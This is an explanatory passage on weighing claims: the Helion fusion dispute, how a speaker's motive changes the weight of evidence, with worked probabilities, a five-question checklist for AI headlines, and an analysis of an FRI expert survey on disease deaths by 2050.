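John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has split with the company, is one of its harshest critics. He says that firing plasmas together as fast as Helion does makes them too unstable to hold their heat. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, replies that Slough relies on outdated models and that the pulses end before many instabilities can grow. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* notes that Helion publishes very little data on its plasma's performance. Without more data, outsiders cannot tell which man is right.

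A motive to make a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working, and its maker would call early results "promising" 90% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. A reader who hears "promising" has no reason to go below 10%, but should go up only to about 11% (0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11).

An independent trial is much more informative. If it passes 80% of working drugs and only 5% of useless ones, a pass raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 64%. Pfizer had billions of dollars at stake in its COVID-19 vaccine, and the power companies had a financial interest in metering electricity, but both were right. Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight, so Helion's admission about 2028 is more convincing than its earlier promises.

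### Checking a new headline

A reader can test most headlines about AI's benefits with five questions:

1. What exactly would have to happen, and by when?
2. What has anyone measured so far: a forecast, a calculation, a result in animals or a result in patients?
3. What is the comparison?
4. Who else would have to act before people benefited?
5. Who gains if readers believe it, and has anyone without that interest checked it?

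The health claim in FRI's 2026 headline about "health and wealth without happiness" includes "over a million fewer deaths" from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from the three diseases in 2050 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. This forecast is precise, but it applies only if AI advances that fast, and nobody can check it until 2050.

The evidence is a survey of opinions, and no patient has yet benefited. About 2.5 million people died of these diseases in 2023, and the experts expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 even with slow AI progress. Deaths fall by two million in the rapid case, but 850,000 of that fall would happen with slow progress too, so rapid AI would account for the other 1.15 million.

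Many of the panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main reason for the fall in the near term. They blamed today's deaths on poverty and weak health systems, so governments and clinics would also have to act. FRI sells no medicines, but it wants people to value its surveys, and some of its panellists work in the AI industry. No independent group has repeated this survey. The headline's "could" is therefore fair, but it supports a hope for 2050 and is not evidence about cures within a decade.
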